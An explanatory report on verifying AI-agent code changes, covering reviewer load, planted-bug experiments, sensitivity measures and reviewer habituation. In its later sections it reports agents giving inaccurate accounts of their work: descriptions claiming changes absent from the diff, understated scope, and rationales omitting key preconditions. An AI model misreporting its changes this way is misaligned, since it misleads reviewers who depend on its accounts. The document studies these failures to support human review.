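# Explaining AI-made code changes so that reviewers can verify rather than trust them

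## What it means to verify a code change instead of trusting it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it takes effect. Most software teams share one body of code, the main code, which programmers do not edit directly. They work on a copy and then ask colleagues to accept the result. Reviewers look for defects and also learn how the rest of the system fits together. AI systems now write many of these changes, faster than people can read them. Reviewers therefore need a way to judge a change with less work than reconstructing it line by line.

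### The parts of a code review

A reviewer usually sees a change as a diff, a display of the lines removed and the lines added. This one is in the programming language C:

```
- mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
+ mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. Both lines compute the midpoint between two whole numbers, `lo` and `hi`. Programs often need a midpoint when they search a sorted list. They check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat. A diff normally includes only a few lines around the change, so a reviewer has to look elsewhere in the code to find out what values `lo` and `hi` can take.

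The author submits the change in a pull request, which combines the diff with a description. The description usually contains a rationale, a natural-language account of what the change does and why it is right. Suppose an AI agent made the midpoint change and gave the rationale "same result, avoids overflow".

Most pull requests also come with tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A test of the midpoint line might supply 2 and 8 and check that the result is 5. Many teams have a server that runs all their tests whenever someone opens or updates a pull request. A pass means the program gave the expected output on the inputs someone thought to test.

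*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how code changes are reviewed at the company. Engineers submit each change with a description and a test plan. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer approves the change or the author gives up on it. An approved change then joins the main code, which programmers call merging or landing. Meta releases the new code in stages and watches for trouble, so that engineers can withdraw it quickly. An approval records one person's judgement that the change is good enough to merge, but the code may still be wrong.

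### When the author is an AI agent

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that can read a code base, edit files, run commands and open a pull request, with varying amounts of human direction. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani argues that review used to keep pace with coding because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. This no longer holds for agents, which can produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

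Reviewers also lose much of what they used to know about the author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, with matching questions about changes by people and changes by AI. For a human author, 77.9% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. For an AI-authored change, 57.5% named the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent, and only 32.3% named the reputation of the tool. The person who prompted the agent may be answerable for the code without being able to explain it. One respondent wrote that "with AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to".

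The written rationale for a change is also weaker evidence that the change is right when an agent wrote it. A colleague who writes a careful account of a change has at least had to think about it, but an agent can write a fluent account of any change, including a wrong one, with very little effort. Reviewers now have more of this text to read. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that their pull request descriptions grew 76.8% longer after they began working with agents.

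### The load on reviewers

The broadest evidence on review load comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, they compare the change at each adopting firm with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. The estimates are sound only if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI tools.

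Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026 to cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopts coding agents, pull requests rise 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rises 56.1%. Changes wait longer for a reviewer, and the review itself takes longer and produces more comments. The number of resolved tasks rises only 13.7%, an estimate on the border of statistical significance. Bug reports do not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are keeping quality from falling, but adds that firms which pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of failures in production.

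Adams and colleagues report that, over one year at Meta, the significant lines of code per human-landed change rose 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in number to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. In response, Meta lets software review and land the changes that it scores as low-risk, and the system had landed more than 331,000 of them by the time of the paper. Engineers later withdrew these changes a third as often as others, though a lower rate is to be expected because the system selects for safe changes.

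Engineers describe the same pressure. LeadDev, an organisation for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 67% of them said pull requests had grown in size, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the second result, but that result is consistent with the Harvard and Meta data. Some companies deliberately add to the review queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one that has been trying since mid-2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

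Reviewers can also read less instead of letting queues grow longer. Awan found that reviews in open-source projects had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same shift appeared in comparison projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source repositories for AI research, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Someone other than the submitter formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor instead of by pull request. For the contributors who submit the most, the review rate fell below 30%. Volume seems to matter more here than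 whether a change shows signs of AI.

### Is the midpoint change correct?

The agent justifies the midpoint change with two claims, "same result" and "avoids overflow". Both are true in the setting the agent probably had in mind but not in general.

A 32-bit signed integer, the usual type for whole numbers in C, can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number outside that range. If `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, their midpoint, 1,750,000,000, is within the range. But the old line adds the two numbers before halving them, and their sum, 3,500,000,000, is too large. On most machines the sum wraps round to a negative number and the old line gives −397,483,648, but the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined and lets compilers assume that it never happens. The new line halves the difference to get 250,000,000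 and adds that to `lo`, which gives the correct midpoint without overflow.

The "same result" claim fails because of rounding. Integer division in C drops the fraction, so positive results round down (7 / 2 gives 3) and negative results round up (−3 / 2 gives −1). With `lo` = −3 and `hi` = 0, the old line computes −3 / 2 and gives −1. The new line computes 3 / 2, which is 1, adds it to −3, and gives −2.

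The two lines agree whenever 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` and `lo + hi` does not overflow. The sum `lo + hi` equals the difference `hi - lo` plus twice `lo`. Neither the sum nor the difference is negative, so both halvings round down, and they drop the same fraction because the sum and difference differ by an even number. The new line cannot overflow under these conditions either, since no step produces a number larger than `hi`.

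Both halves of the condition matter. If `lo` is 3 and `hi` is 0, the old line gives 1 and the new one gives 2. If `lo` is −2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, the old line correctly gives 0, but the new one overflows on the subtraction, even though the change was described as avoiding overflow.

So the rationale depends on a precondition, something that must be true before the code runs, which the agent did not state. The change is an improvement if `lo` and `hi` are list positions counted from zero, but a bug if they are temperatures or map coordinates, and the two lines of the diff don't show which they are. Many reviewers have this problem on a larger scale. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects will reach.

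### Three questions to ask of an explanation

A reviewer trusts an explanation by accepting it because of where it came from, and verifies it by doing a check whose result would be different if the explanation were false. An explanation is verifiable if a reviewer could find out that it was false without redoing the work or relying on whoever wrote it. For any explanation, a reviewer can therefore ask whether a false one could be detected, how much effort checking it takes compared with redoing the work, and who produced it and who re-runs it.

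If the agent had written "cleaner and more robust", the explanation would have been too vague for any fact about the program to contradict. "Same result" is more useful to a reviewer because a single counterexample, an input on which the claim fails, is enough to refute it. The reviewer still needs a way to find one. Someone who tries the two midpoint lines on ordinary positive numbers will see them agree every time, and may become more confident in a false claim.

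The effort needed for verification varies enormously, even for one claim. Anyone can check the pair −3 and 0 with a minute's arithmetic, no matter who suggested it. Showing that no such pair exists by trying every one is impractical, because two 32-bit integers have 2<sup>64</sup> combinations and a computer that tried a billion per second would need nearly 600 years. The short argument about even numbers and rounding proves the non-negative case in a few lines, but somebody has to find it and the reviewer has to follow it. Some reviewers go as far as redoing the work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% said that they re-implement or partly rewrite difficult logic when they check an AI-authored change, compared with 11.1% for a human-authored one. That can be a good check, but it uses up much of the time that the agent saved.

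The source of the evidence matters because an agent can be wrong about its own checks. If it reports that all tests pass, the reviewer has to trust that report unless the team's own server runs the tests too. But the agent may also have written the tests. An agent that treats `lo` and `hi` as list positions will probably test them as list positions, and those tests will pass on any machine. The same worry applies to reviews by AI, and 47% of LeadDev's respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

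No check removes trust altogether. A reviewer who re-runs the tests still relies on the compiler, the server and the expected outputs in the tests. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check's result to be valid. Still, trusting a compiler that thousands of people use every day is much better than trusting an agent's account of one change.

### What reviewers say they want

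Most reviewers say that they hold AI-authored changes to a higher standard. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% reported that they require more evidence for these changes than for human-authored ones, 27.6% about the same, and the rest less. The survey also asked what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it, and allowed one answer for each kind of author:

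| What most often suffices for approval | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The fall for explanations could be chance, since it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The other two shifts are unlikely to be. More respondents said that they run or inspect tests when the author is an AI (65.0%) than when the author is human (52.1%). They use tests to investigate an AI-authored change but are less willing to approve it on the basis of tests alone. They were also more likely to say that they would block an AI-authored change when part of it is probably right but they cannot verify that part in time (43.9%, against 19.4% for a human-authored change).

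These are stated preferences. Rahman and colleagues note that self-reports can differ from practice, and there are reasons to expect that here. They cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labeled as human- or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Most LeadDev respondents, a different group, also described doing less than reasoning through every critical case: 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

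Reviewers who reason through the critical cases themselves don't have to rely on the agent's word, but this is slow and works only if they think of the right cases. A reviewer of the midpoint change who never considers negative numbers will reason carefully and still approve the bug. The survey cannot show how often that happens. To find out, researchers plant bugs in code and measure the catch rate, the share of defective changes that reviewers reject or correct.

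### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can reduce the amount of reasoning that a reviewer has to do unaided:

- A written rationale gives the author's reasons in ordinary language, and the reviewer has to connect them to the code.
- Tests run the changed code on selected inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.
- A behaviour comparison runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and displays any differences, such as −1 against −2.
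- Assertions and specifications set out precisely what must hold, for example 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`, so that the reviewer can judge a short statement in place of the code.
- A formal proof connects the code to a specification in steps that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm.
- Translation validation and other equivalence checks search for an input on which the new code departs from what the old code defined, or show that there is none, a relation known as refinement.
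- An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in a change and reports them to the reviewer, who then has to decide whether the critic is right.

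## How planted-bug experiments work, and what reviewers catch from the diff alone

To tell whether a rationale, a test or a proof helps reviewers, researchers need to know how well reviewers find defects without it. They can't measure this on ordinary projects, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed. In a planted-bug experiment, the researchers insert the defects, so they know which changes a reviewer should reject. Participants in the experiments below mainly read the diff and the surrounding code.

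### Designing the experiment

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that appear late in a diff. They wrote a change to five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. One was a corner case, a mistake at the edge of a range of inputs. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels above 2. The other was a missing `break`, the statement that ends one branch of a multi-way choice. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then continued into the next branch, which doubled the cost.

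The researchers chose common kinds of bugs. They wrote new code so that nobody would already know it, and made the two buggy files independent of each other and almost equal in length. They randomized which bug each participant saw first, so that skilled and unskilled reviewers would be spread over both groups. They told participants to review as they normally would and didn't mention bugs, because people who know that a bug is there search for it differently. They tested the task on 15 people in four rounds, improved it each time, and left those results out of the analysis. They had calculated that they needed at least 92 participants and ended with 106.

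Researchers can also use bugs that programmers made by accident. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) found such bugs in old changes to Apache Commons Lang, a library of Java utilities, by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had last touched the repaired lines. These bugs are realistic, but they can be too hard to find in a short experiment. In a trial run, none of 20 graduate students found the defects in three of the changes, which dealt with hexadecimal and octal numbers.

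A good experiment also includes correct changes, to show how often reviewers object to code that has nothing wrong with it. The experimenter has to be sure these changes are correct, but Yu, Cogo and colleagues could say only that nobody had yet found a defect in their two bug-free changes.

The last choice is what counts as catching a bug. Some researchers record whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the change. This resembles the decision that matters in practice, but it also credits reviewers who reject a defective change for the wrong reason. Fregnan and colleagues counted a bug as found only if the reviewer clearly described it in a nearby comment. One researcher judged the comments and a second checked the judgements.

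### Why a catch rate alone misleads

Suppose an experimenter uses the midpoint change in two programs. It is correct in one, where `lo` and `hi` are list positions, and a bug in the other, where they are map coordinates. The two diffs are identical, so reviewers who see only the diff will reject both changes equally often. If 60% reject the buggy change, 60% will also reject the correct one, so the catch rate doesn't show that reviewers can tell the two apart.

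The false rejection rate, the share of correct changes that reviewers reject, exposes this. Psychologists combine the two rates into a sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The formula assumes that every change arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if that suspicion passes a personal threshold. Defective changes arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, d′ is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. A stricter reviewer has a lower threshold and rejects more changes of both kinds, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

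Three invented groups of reviewers show the difference:

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Strict | 80% | 57% | 0.67 |
| Discerning | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |

The strict group catches the most bugs but is no better than the lenient group at telling good changes from bad ones. The discerning group is much better at this, although it catches no more bugs than the lenient group. For the two midpoint diffs, d′ is zero and can rise only if reviewers learn what values `lo` and `hi` can take, which the diff does not show.

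An explanation that comes with a code change might help reviewers see which changes are wrong, or it might only make them more suspicious or more trusting in general. An experiment can separate these effects only if it includes correct changes as well as changes with planted bugs.

### How many defects get through

A team also wants to know what share of the changes it accepts are defective. That depends on the base rate, the share that were defective before review. Take 1,000 changes, 10% of them defective, and the lenient reviewers from the table:

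| | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Accepted | 50 | 675 | 725 |

Of the 725 accepted changes, 50 (6.9%) are defective. Reviewers caught half the defective changes, but the defective share fell by less than a third because they also rejected a quarter of the good ones. More than four in five of the changes they rejected were good. The strict reviewers would lower the defective share to 4.9%, but they would also reject 513 of the 900 good changes.

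If 30% of the submitted changes were defective, the lenient reviewers would accept 150 bad ones and 525 good ones, so 22% of the accepted changes would be defective. A team that takes on a less reliable coding agent can therefore end up with far more bugs even if its reviewers are as accurate as before. This calculation covers only the first decision on each change. Authors revise rejected changes and resubmit them, so a false rejection usually delays a change rather than losing it.

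Real projects have rates of roughly this size. Yu, Cogo and colleagues traced bug fixes back through the history of two projects. They linked a later fix to about 9% of the changes in Apache Commons Lang and 21% of those in Qt, a toolkit for building applications. These changes had already been merged, so the figures are comparable with the 6.9%, not the 10%. The tracing method also wrongly links some changes to fixes and misses others that it should link.

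A catch rate of 50% is a fairly generous assumption too. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 49% of participants found the corner case and 47% found the missing `break`. Only 26 of the 106 found both, and 30 found neither, even though the change was about 250 lines long and reviewing it required no knowledge of a larger system. For the older bugs from Apache Commons Lang, reviewers without special help found on average 12% of the known defects in the changes they received.

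### Complex code and AI labels

Some of this variation comes from the code itself. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision. A revision is a small edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment, which others can accept with one click on sites such as GitHub. The researchers varied the code's complexity, whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label.

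Singh and colleagues sorted the decisions into three groups. Accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one was appropriate. Accepting an incorrect one was over-compliance, which lowers the catch rate, and rejecting a correct one was under-compliance, which raises the false rejection rate. Over-compliance rose significantly when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that complex code takes more mental effort and leaves people less certain, so they rely on the suggestion they are given. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that bugs in complex code are harder to see.

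The researchers found no support for the idea that the label affected decisions, or that it matters more when the code is complex. They could have missed a small effect, since the 385 people were divided among several conditions. Most practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they require more evidence for AI-authored changes, but a large difference in behaviour should have shown up in this study.

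Earlier experiments on authorship labels had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which Huang and colleagues gave 37 students code changes labeled as coming from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labeled changes slightly less often, but the machine was an automatic repair tool that predated language models. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code written by a language model. Those who knew that a model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

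*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software engineers from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading had to come from the label.

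The engineers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length either way, which suggests that they read unlabelled code just as closely and did not skim it. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged both kinds by the same criteria.

Reviewers who spend more time do not necessarily catch more bugs. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not score whether participants found them. Their label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from using the prompt rather than from distrust of AI.

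All of these experiments on labels provide evidence about the reviewer's attitude, but of these, only Tang and colleagues' work tests whether people can find the mistakes that language models make. Those mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones researchers plant.

### How the diff is presented

Reviewers tend to read a diff in the order their software displays it. Bacchelli's *Code review effectiveness* reports that reviewers began with the first file in more than half of the reviews he and his colleagues studied. GitHub and similar tools sort files alphabetically, so a file's name affects how soon anyone reads it.

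File position mattered for one of the two bugs planted by Fregnan and colleagues. When the corner case was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants found it (61%). When it was in the last file, 18 of 50 did (36%). Participants also found the missing `break` more often when it was in the first file (52% against 43%), but that difference could easily be chance. They had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said afterwards that the position of the bugs had not affected whether they found them, so reviewers' accounts of their own reviewing are evidently a poor guide to what influences it.

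The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that later files receive fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of each file's changes and whether it contained tests. Bacchelli describes another experiment in which some reviewers saw the test file before the code it tested. Those reviewers were much more likely to find a bug in the tests and no less likely to find the bugs in the code.

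Fregnan and colleagues suggest that code authors tell reviewers where to start. That is sensible advice for a colleague who knows which part was difficult, but if the author is an agent, the reviewer's attention then depends on the agent's own judgement of where it might have gone wrong.

Developers are often advised to split a large change into coherent parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase et al., 2018) tested this advice with 28 professional developers and students. The participants first added three features to a small arcade game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, which added a new behaviour for one enemy and reorganised the code that all enemies share. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them separately. The researchers had planted three bugs.

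Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more bugs. The group with one pull request found 20 bugs in total and the group with two found 17, out of a possible 42 each, a difference well within chance. Both groups took about the same time. Reviewers made six false reports, comments that pointed to a problem where there was none, on the combined change and one on the split change. For instance, one reviewer of the combined change objected that a loop variable was never used, when its purpose was to count the repetitions.

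If this holds up, splitting raises sensitivity by reducing false alarms, an effect that would not show up in an experiment that counted only caught bugs. But the finding is based on seven comments. Its p-value is 0.03, meaning that if splitting had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time. The researchers also ran several such tests without correcting for multiple testing. The usual correction for the three tests on comments alone would require a p-value below 0.017.

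Risk scores are a more direct way to steer attention. Yu, Cogo and colleagues built Gherald, a tool that shows how risky a change looks based on the project's history. A change's author gets a higher score if they have made few earlier changes, have not been active recently or do not know the files. The scores for files and methods (the named blocks of code in a Java program) rise with the number of recent bugs in them. Gherald does not point to any particular mistake.

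Each participant reviewed three changes, at least one of them with no known defect. Those who saw the scores found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for those who did not. Thirteen of the 26 who saw the scores found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 who did not. The group with scores was also better at ranking the changes by risk. The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is fragile. The researchers had planned for 106 participants and ended with 48 valid ones. They tested only for an improvement, which gave a p-value of 0.03. Testing for a change in either direction would give about 0.06.

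The experiment also counted only known defects and ignored everything else that participants reported. A warning that a change is risky may help reviewers look in the right place, or it may just make them complain more. The experiment included bug-free changes that could have helped to show which, but nobody can calculate d′ without a count of false alarms. It is also unclear how the author's score should work for a coding agent, which may have made hundreds of changes to a project without remembering any of them.

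### Does reviewing many agent changes make people less careful?

A planted-bug experiment usually lasts an hour or less, and the participants know that researchers will look at their work. Someone who reviews agents' changes every day for months may behave differently. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in open-source GitHub projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews from about seven months in 2025, so the agents were considerably weaker than current ones.

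The researchers sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience with agents and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. The share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments per review on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

Individual reviewers probably changed by less than 14.5 points. The last tenth appears to consist of reviews by people who had already reviewed a great many agent changes, and those people may have been more lenient from the start. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing earlier and later reviews by the same people. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, which is less than half as much but very unlikely to be due to chance. About half of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

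Yu, Jia and colleagues tested several explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests. The typical agent change did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not simply receiving easier work. They also did not become more lenient towards everyone. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's in the same projects, but by June the approval rate for agents was about 10 points higher than for people. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, though the two are hard to separate because they always increase together.

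The researchers consider two main explanations. Reviewers may habituate, meaning that they stop looking carefully after many uneventful approvals. Or their trust may become better calibrated, because they have learned what the agents do well or because the agents have improved. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also had the largest drop in comments. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

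More approvals and fewer comments are weaker evidence of declining care than they seem. If an agent's code improves, a reviewer who reads every line as carefully as before will find less to object to, and so will approve more and comment less. The other sign of declining care is equally ambiguous. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time the change spent waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

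The approval rate cannot decide the matter, as a continuation of the earlier example shows. Suppose the lenient reviewers start out approving 72.5% of changes and later approve nearly 90%. At least three different developments could produce that rise:

| | Defective before review | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approved | Defective among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 50% | 25% | 72.5% | 6.9% |
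| Reviewers become laxer | 10% | 27% | 10% | 88% | 8.3% |
| Reviewers recognise good changes better | 10% | 50% | 10% | 86% | 5.8% |
| The agent improves and reviewers become laxer | 5% | 27% | 10% | 89% | 4.1% |

In the second row, d′ is still 0.67, but the reviewers have raised their threshold for rejection, so more of the accepted code is defective. In the third row, they have become more discerning. In the last row, they catch just as few bugs as in the second, but the agent makes so many fewer bugs that relaxing was arguably reasonable. The three outcomes are almost impossible to tell apart from approval rates alone.

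To distinguish them, someone has to find out which approved changes were defective. Yu, Jia and colleagues don't have that data, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational if the agents improved. They recommend that teams rotate the reviewers of agents' work and re-check changes from long runs of approvals by one reviewer. If teams chose some of those changes at random and recorded the bugs they found, the second reviews would also begin to provide the missing data.

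## Written rationales and change descriptions

In most of these experiments, reviewers worked from the code. When an agent opens a pull request, it also supplies a written rationale, which takes a minute or so to read. A good rationale could save the reviewer a long search through the rest of the program, but a persuasive but flawed one could lead them to approve a bug.

### How an agent produces a rationale

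A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities computed from the preceding text. When an agent describes a change, that text usually includes the task, the files it has read, the output of its commands and the diff. The rationale is a likely continuation of that text, and the process of generating it doesn't include comparing the finished sentences with what the program does. Training on human approval can also reward text that convinces people, whether or not it is accurate.

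The rationale may also differ from whatever led the model to make the change. Even a faithful record of the model's reasoning would not make the change correct. The new midpoint line works for list positions because of how integer arithmetic behaves and because list positions are never negative, and it would work equally well if the agent had copied it from a textbook.

Some systems tie parts of the explanation to things that actually happened. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one called AutoSD. It receives faulty code and a failing test. A language model writes a hypothesis about the cause, a prediction and an experiment, such as stopping the program at a certain line and printing a variable. An ordinary debugger runs the experiment and returns the real value, then the model decides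 whether the hypothesis holds. After at most three rounds, the model writes a patch, and the developer can read the log of hypotheses and results as an explanation.

Kang and colleagues also tried letting the model invent the debugger's results. The share of runs that produced a patch passing all the tests fell from 73% to 63%. With real results, patches were more likely to pass when the model had declared its debugging finished, but the reverse was true with invented results. It matters who ran the experiment, because a developer cannot tell from the log's wording whether a value came from the debugger or the model.

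### Three ways a rationale can fail

An agent can misdescribe the diff. For example, it might write that it corrected the midpoint calculation and added a test for large values when the diff contains no test. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the description with the diff, and hardly needs to understand the code to do so.

An agent can also describe the diff correctly but reason wrongly about it. Suppose it wrote that the new line never overflows "because subtracting one integer from another gives a smaller number". That reasoning fails when `lo` is negative. To catch this error, the reviewer has to check each step of the argument.

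Finally, a rationale can be true of the case the agent had in mind but omit the fact that matters. "Same result, avoids overflow" omits the condition 0 ≤ `lo`. The other required condition, `lo` ≤ `hi`, often appears in the code a line or two above the midpoint calculation, but whether `lo` can be negative depends on code elsewhere. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has no statement about the missing condition to question.

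### How often descriptions and diffs disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked whether the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests matched the code changes. The pull requests were made by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Each received a similarity score based on whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The researchers classed 406, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

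The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes that were not in the diff. In 22.0% it understated the scope of the change, and in 18.8% it left placeholder or boilerplate text.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Merged pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours if they were highly inconsistent and 16.0 hours if they were not. Both differences remained after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the averages depend heavily on a few slow cases. The breakdown by agent, which leaves out 3 of the 115 merged inconsistent pull requests, implies averages of about 34 hours for the inconsistent ones and 13 for the others.

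Some of these pull requests were probably never finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. If an agent announces a plan and changes nothing, the description is wrong but unlikely to mislead anyone.

The 1.7% is therefore an approximate rate of gross mismatches. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, about a quarter of the pull requests flagged by the score were false alarms, and the score missed 45% of the real mismatches. The score also does not depend on what the code does, so "Same result, avoids overflow" would probably count as a good match for the midpoint diff.

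The layout of a description is even weaker evidence that it is true. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied 33,596 agent pull requests from the same collection and found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster reviews. OpenAI Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. People merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest rate of the five agents, and the median time from opening to closing was 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. That is too short to review much code, so many of these developers had presumably either inspected the work beforehand or decided not to. Watanabe and colleagues note that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

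### Cross-examining the model

Wrong arguments are harder to count because someone has to understand each bug. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), experienced programmers judged 1,756 explanations from three systems that repair bugs automatically. Two people compared each explanation with the developer's own fix, each taking about three minutes. They found 69.3% of the explanations wrong. The systems used CodeLlama 13B and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date, so current agents may do much better.

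In one example, a Java function that returns stored text failed when the text was null, meaning that nothing was stored. One system explained that the function should not return the stored text at all in this case, which is wrong because the text is usually the right answer. Its patch was plausible, meaning that it passed every available test, but incorrect. A second system correctly identified the missing null check and produced a correct patch. A reviewer who knew the code could have used the first system's bad explanation as a reason to reject its patch, even though the patch had passed the tests.

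Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a tool, MetaReJ, that looks for wrong explanations by questioning the model that wrote them:

1. It rewrites the faulty program in several ways. Some versions keep the same bug, for example by rearranging the `if` statements. Others contain a different bug, for example because `>=` has become `>`. The tool runs the tests to confirm that the first group fails the same tests as the original and the second group fails different ones.
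2. It shows the model its original patch and asks how to fix each new version.
3. It asks the model whether each of these new explanations also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes for versions with the same bug and no for versions with a different one.

MetaReJ normally uses five versions of each kind. If more than half of the answers are wrong, counting "not sure" as half an error, it flags the original explanation as wrong. The idea is that a model that understood the bug should recognise it in another form.

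On average, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were wrong, and it flagged 64% of all the wrong ones. The first figure is high in large part because 69% of the explanations in the sample were wrong. MetaReJ also flagged about 20% of the correct explanations, for a d′ of roughly 1.2. Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 explanations and only 100 were wrong. At the same rates, the tool would flag 64 of the wrong ones and 180 of the correct ones, so about three in four warnings would be false.

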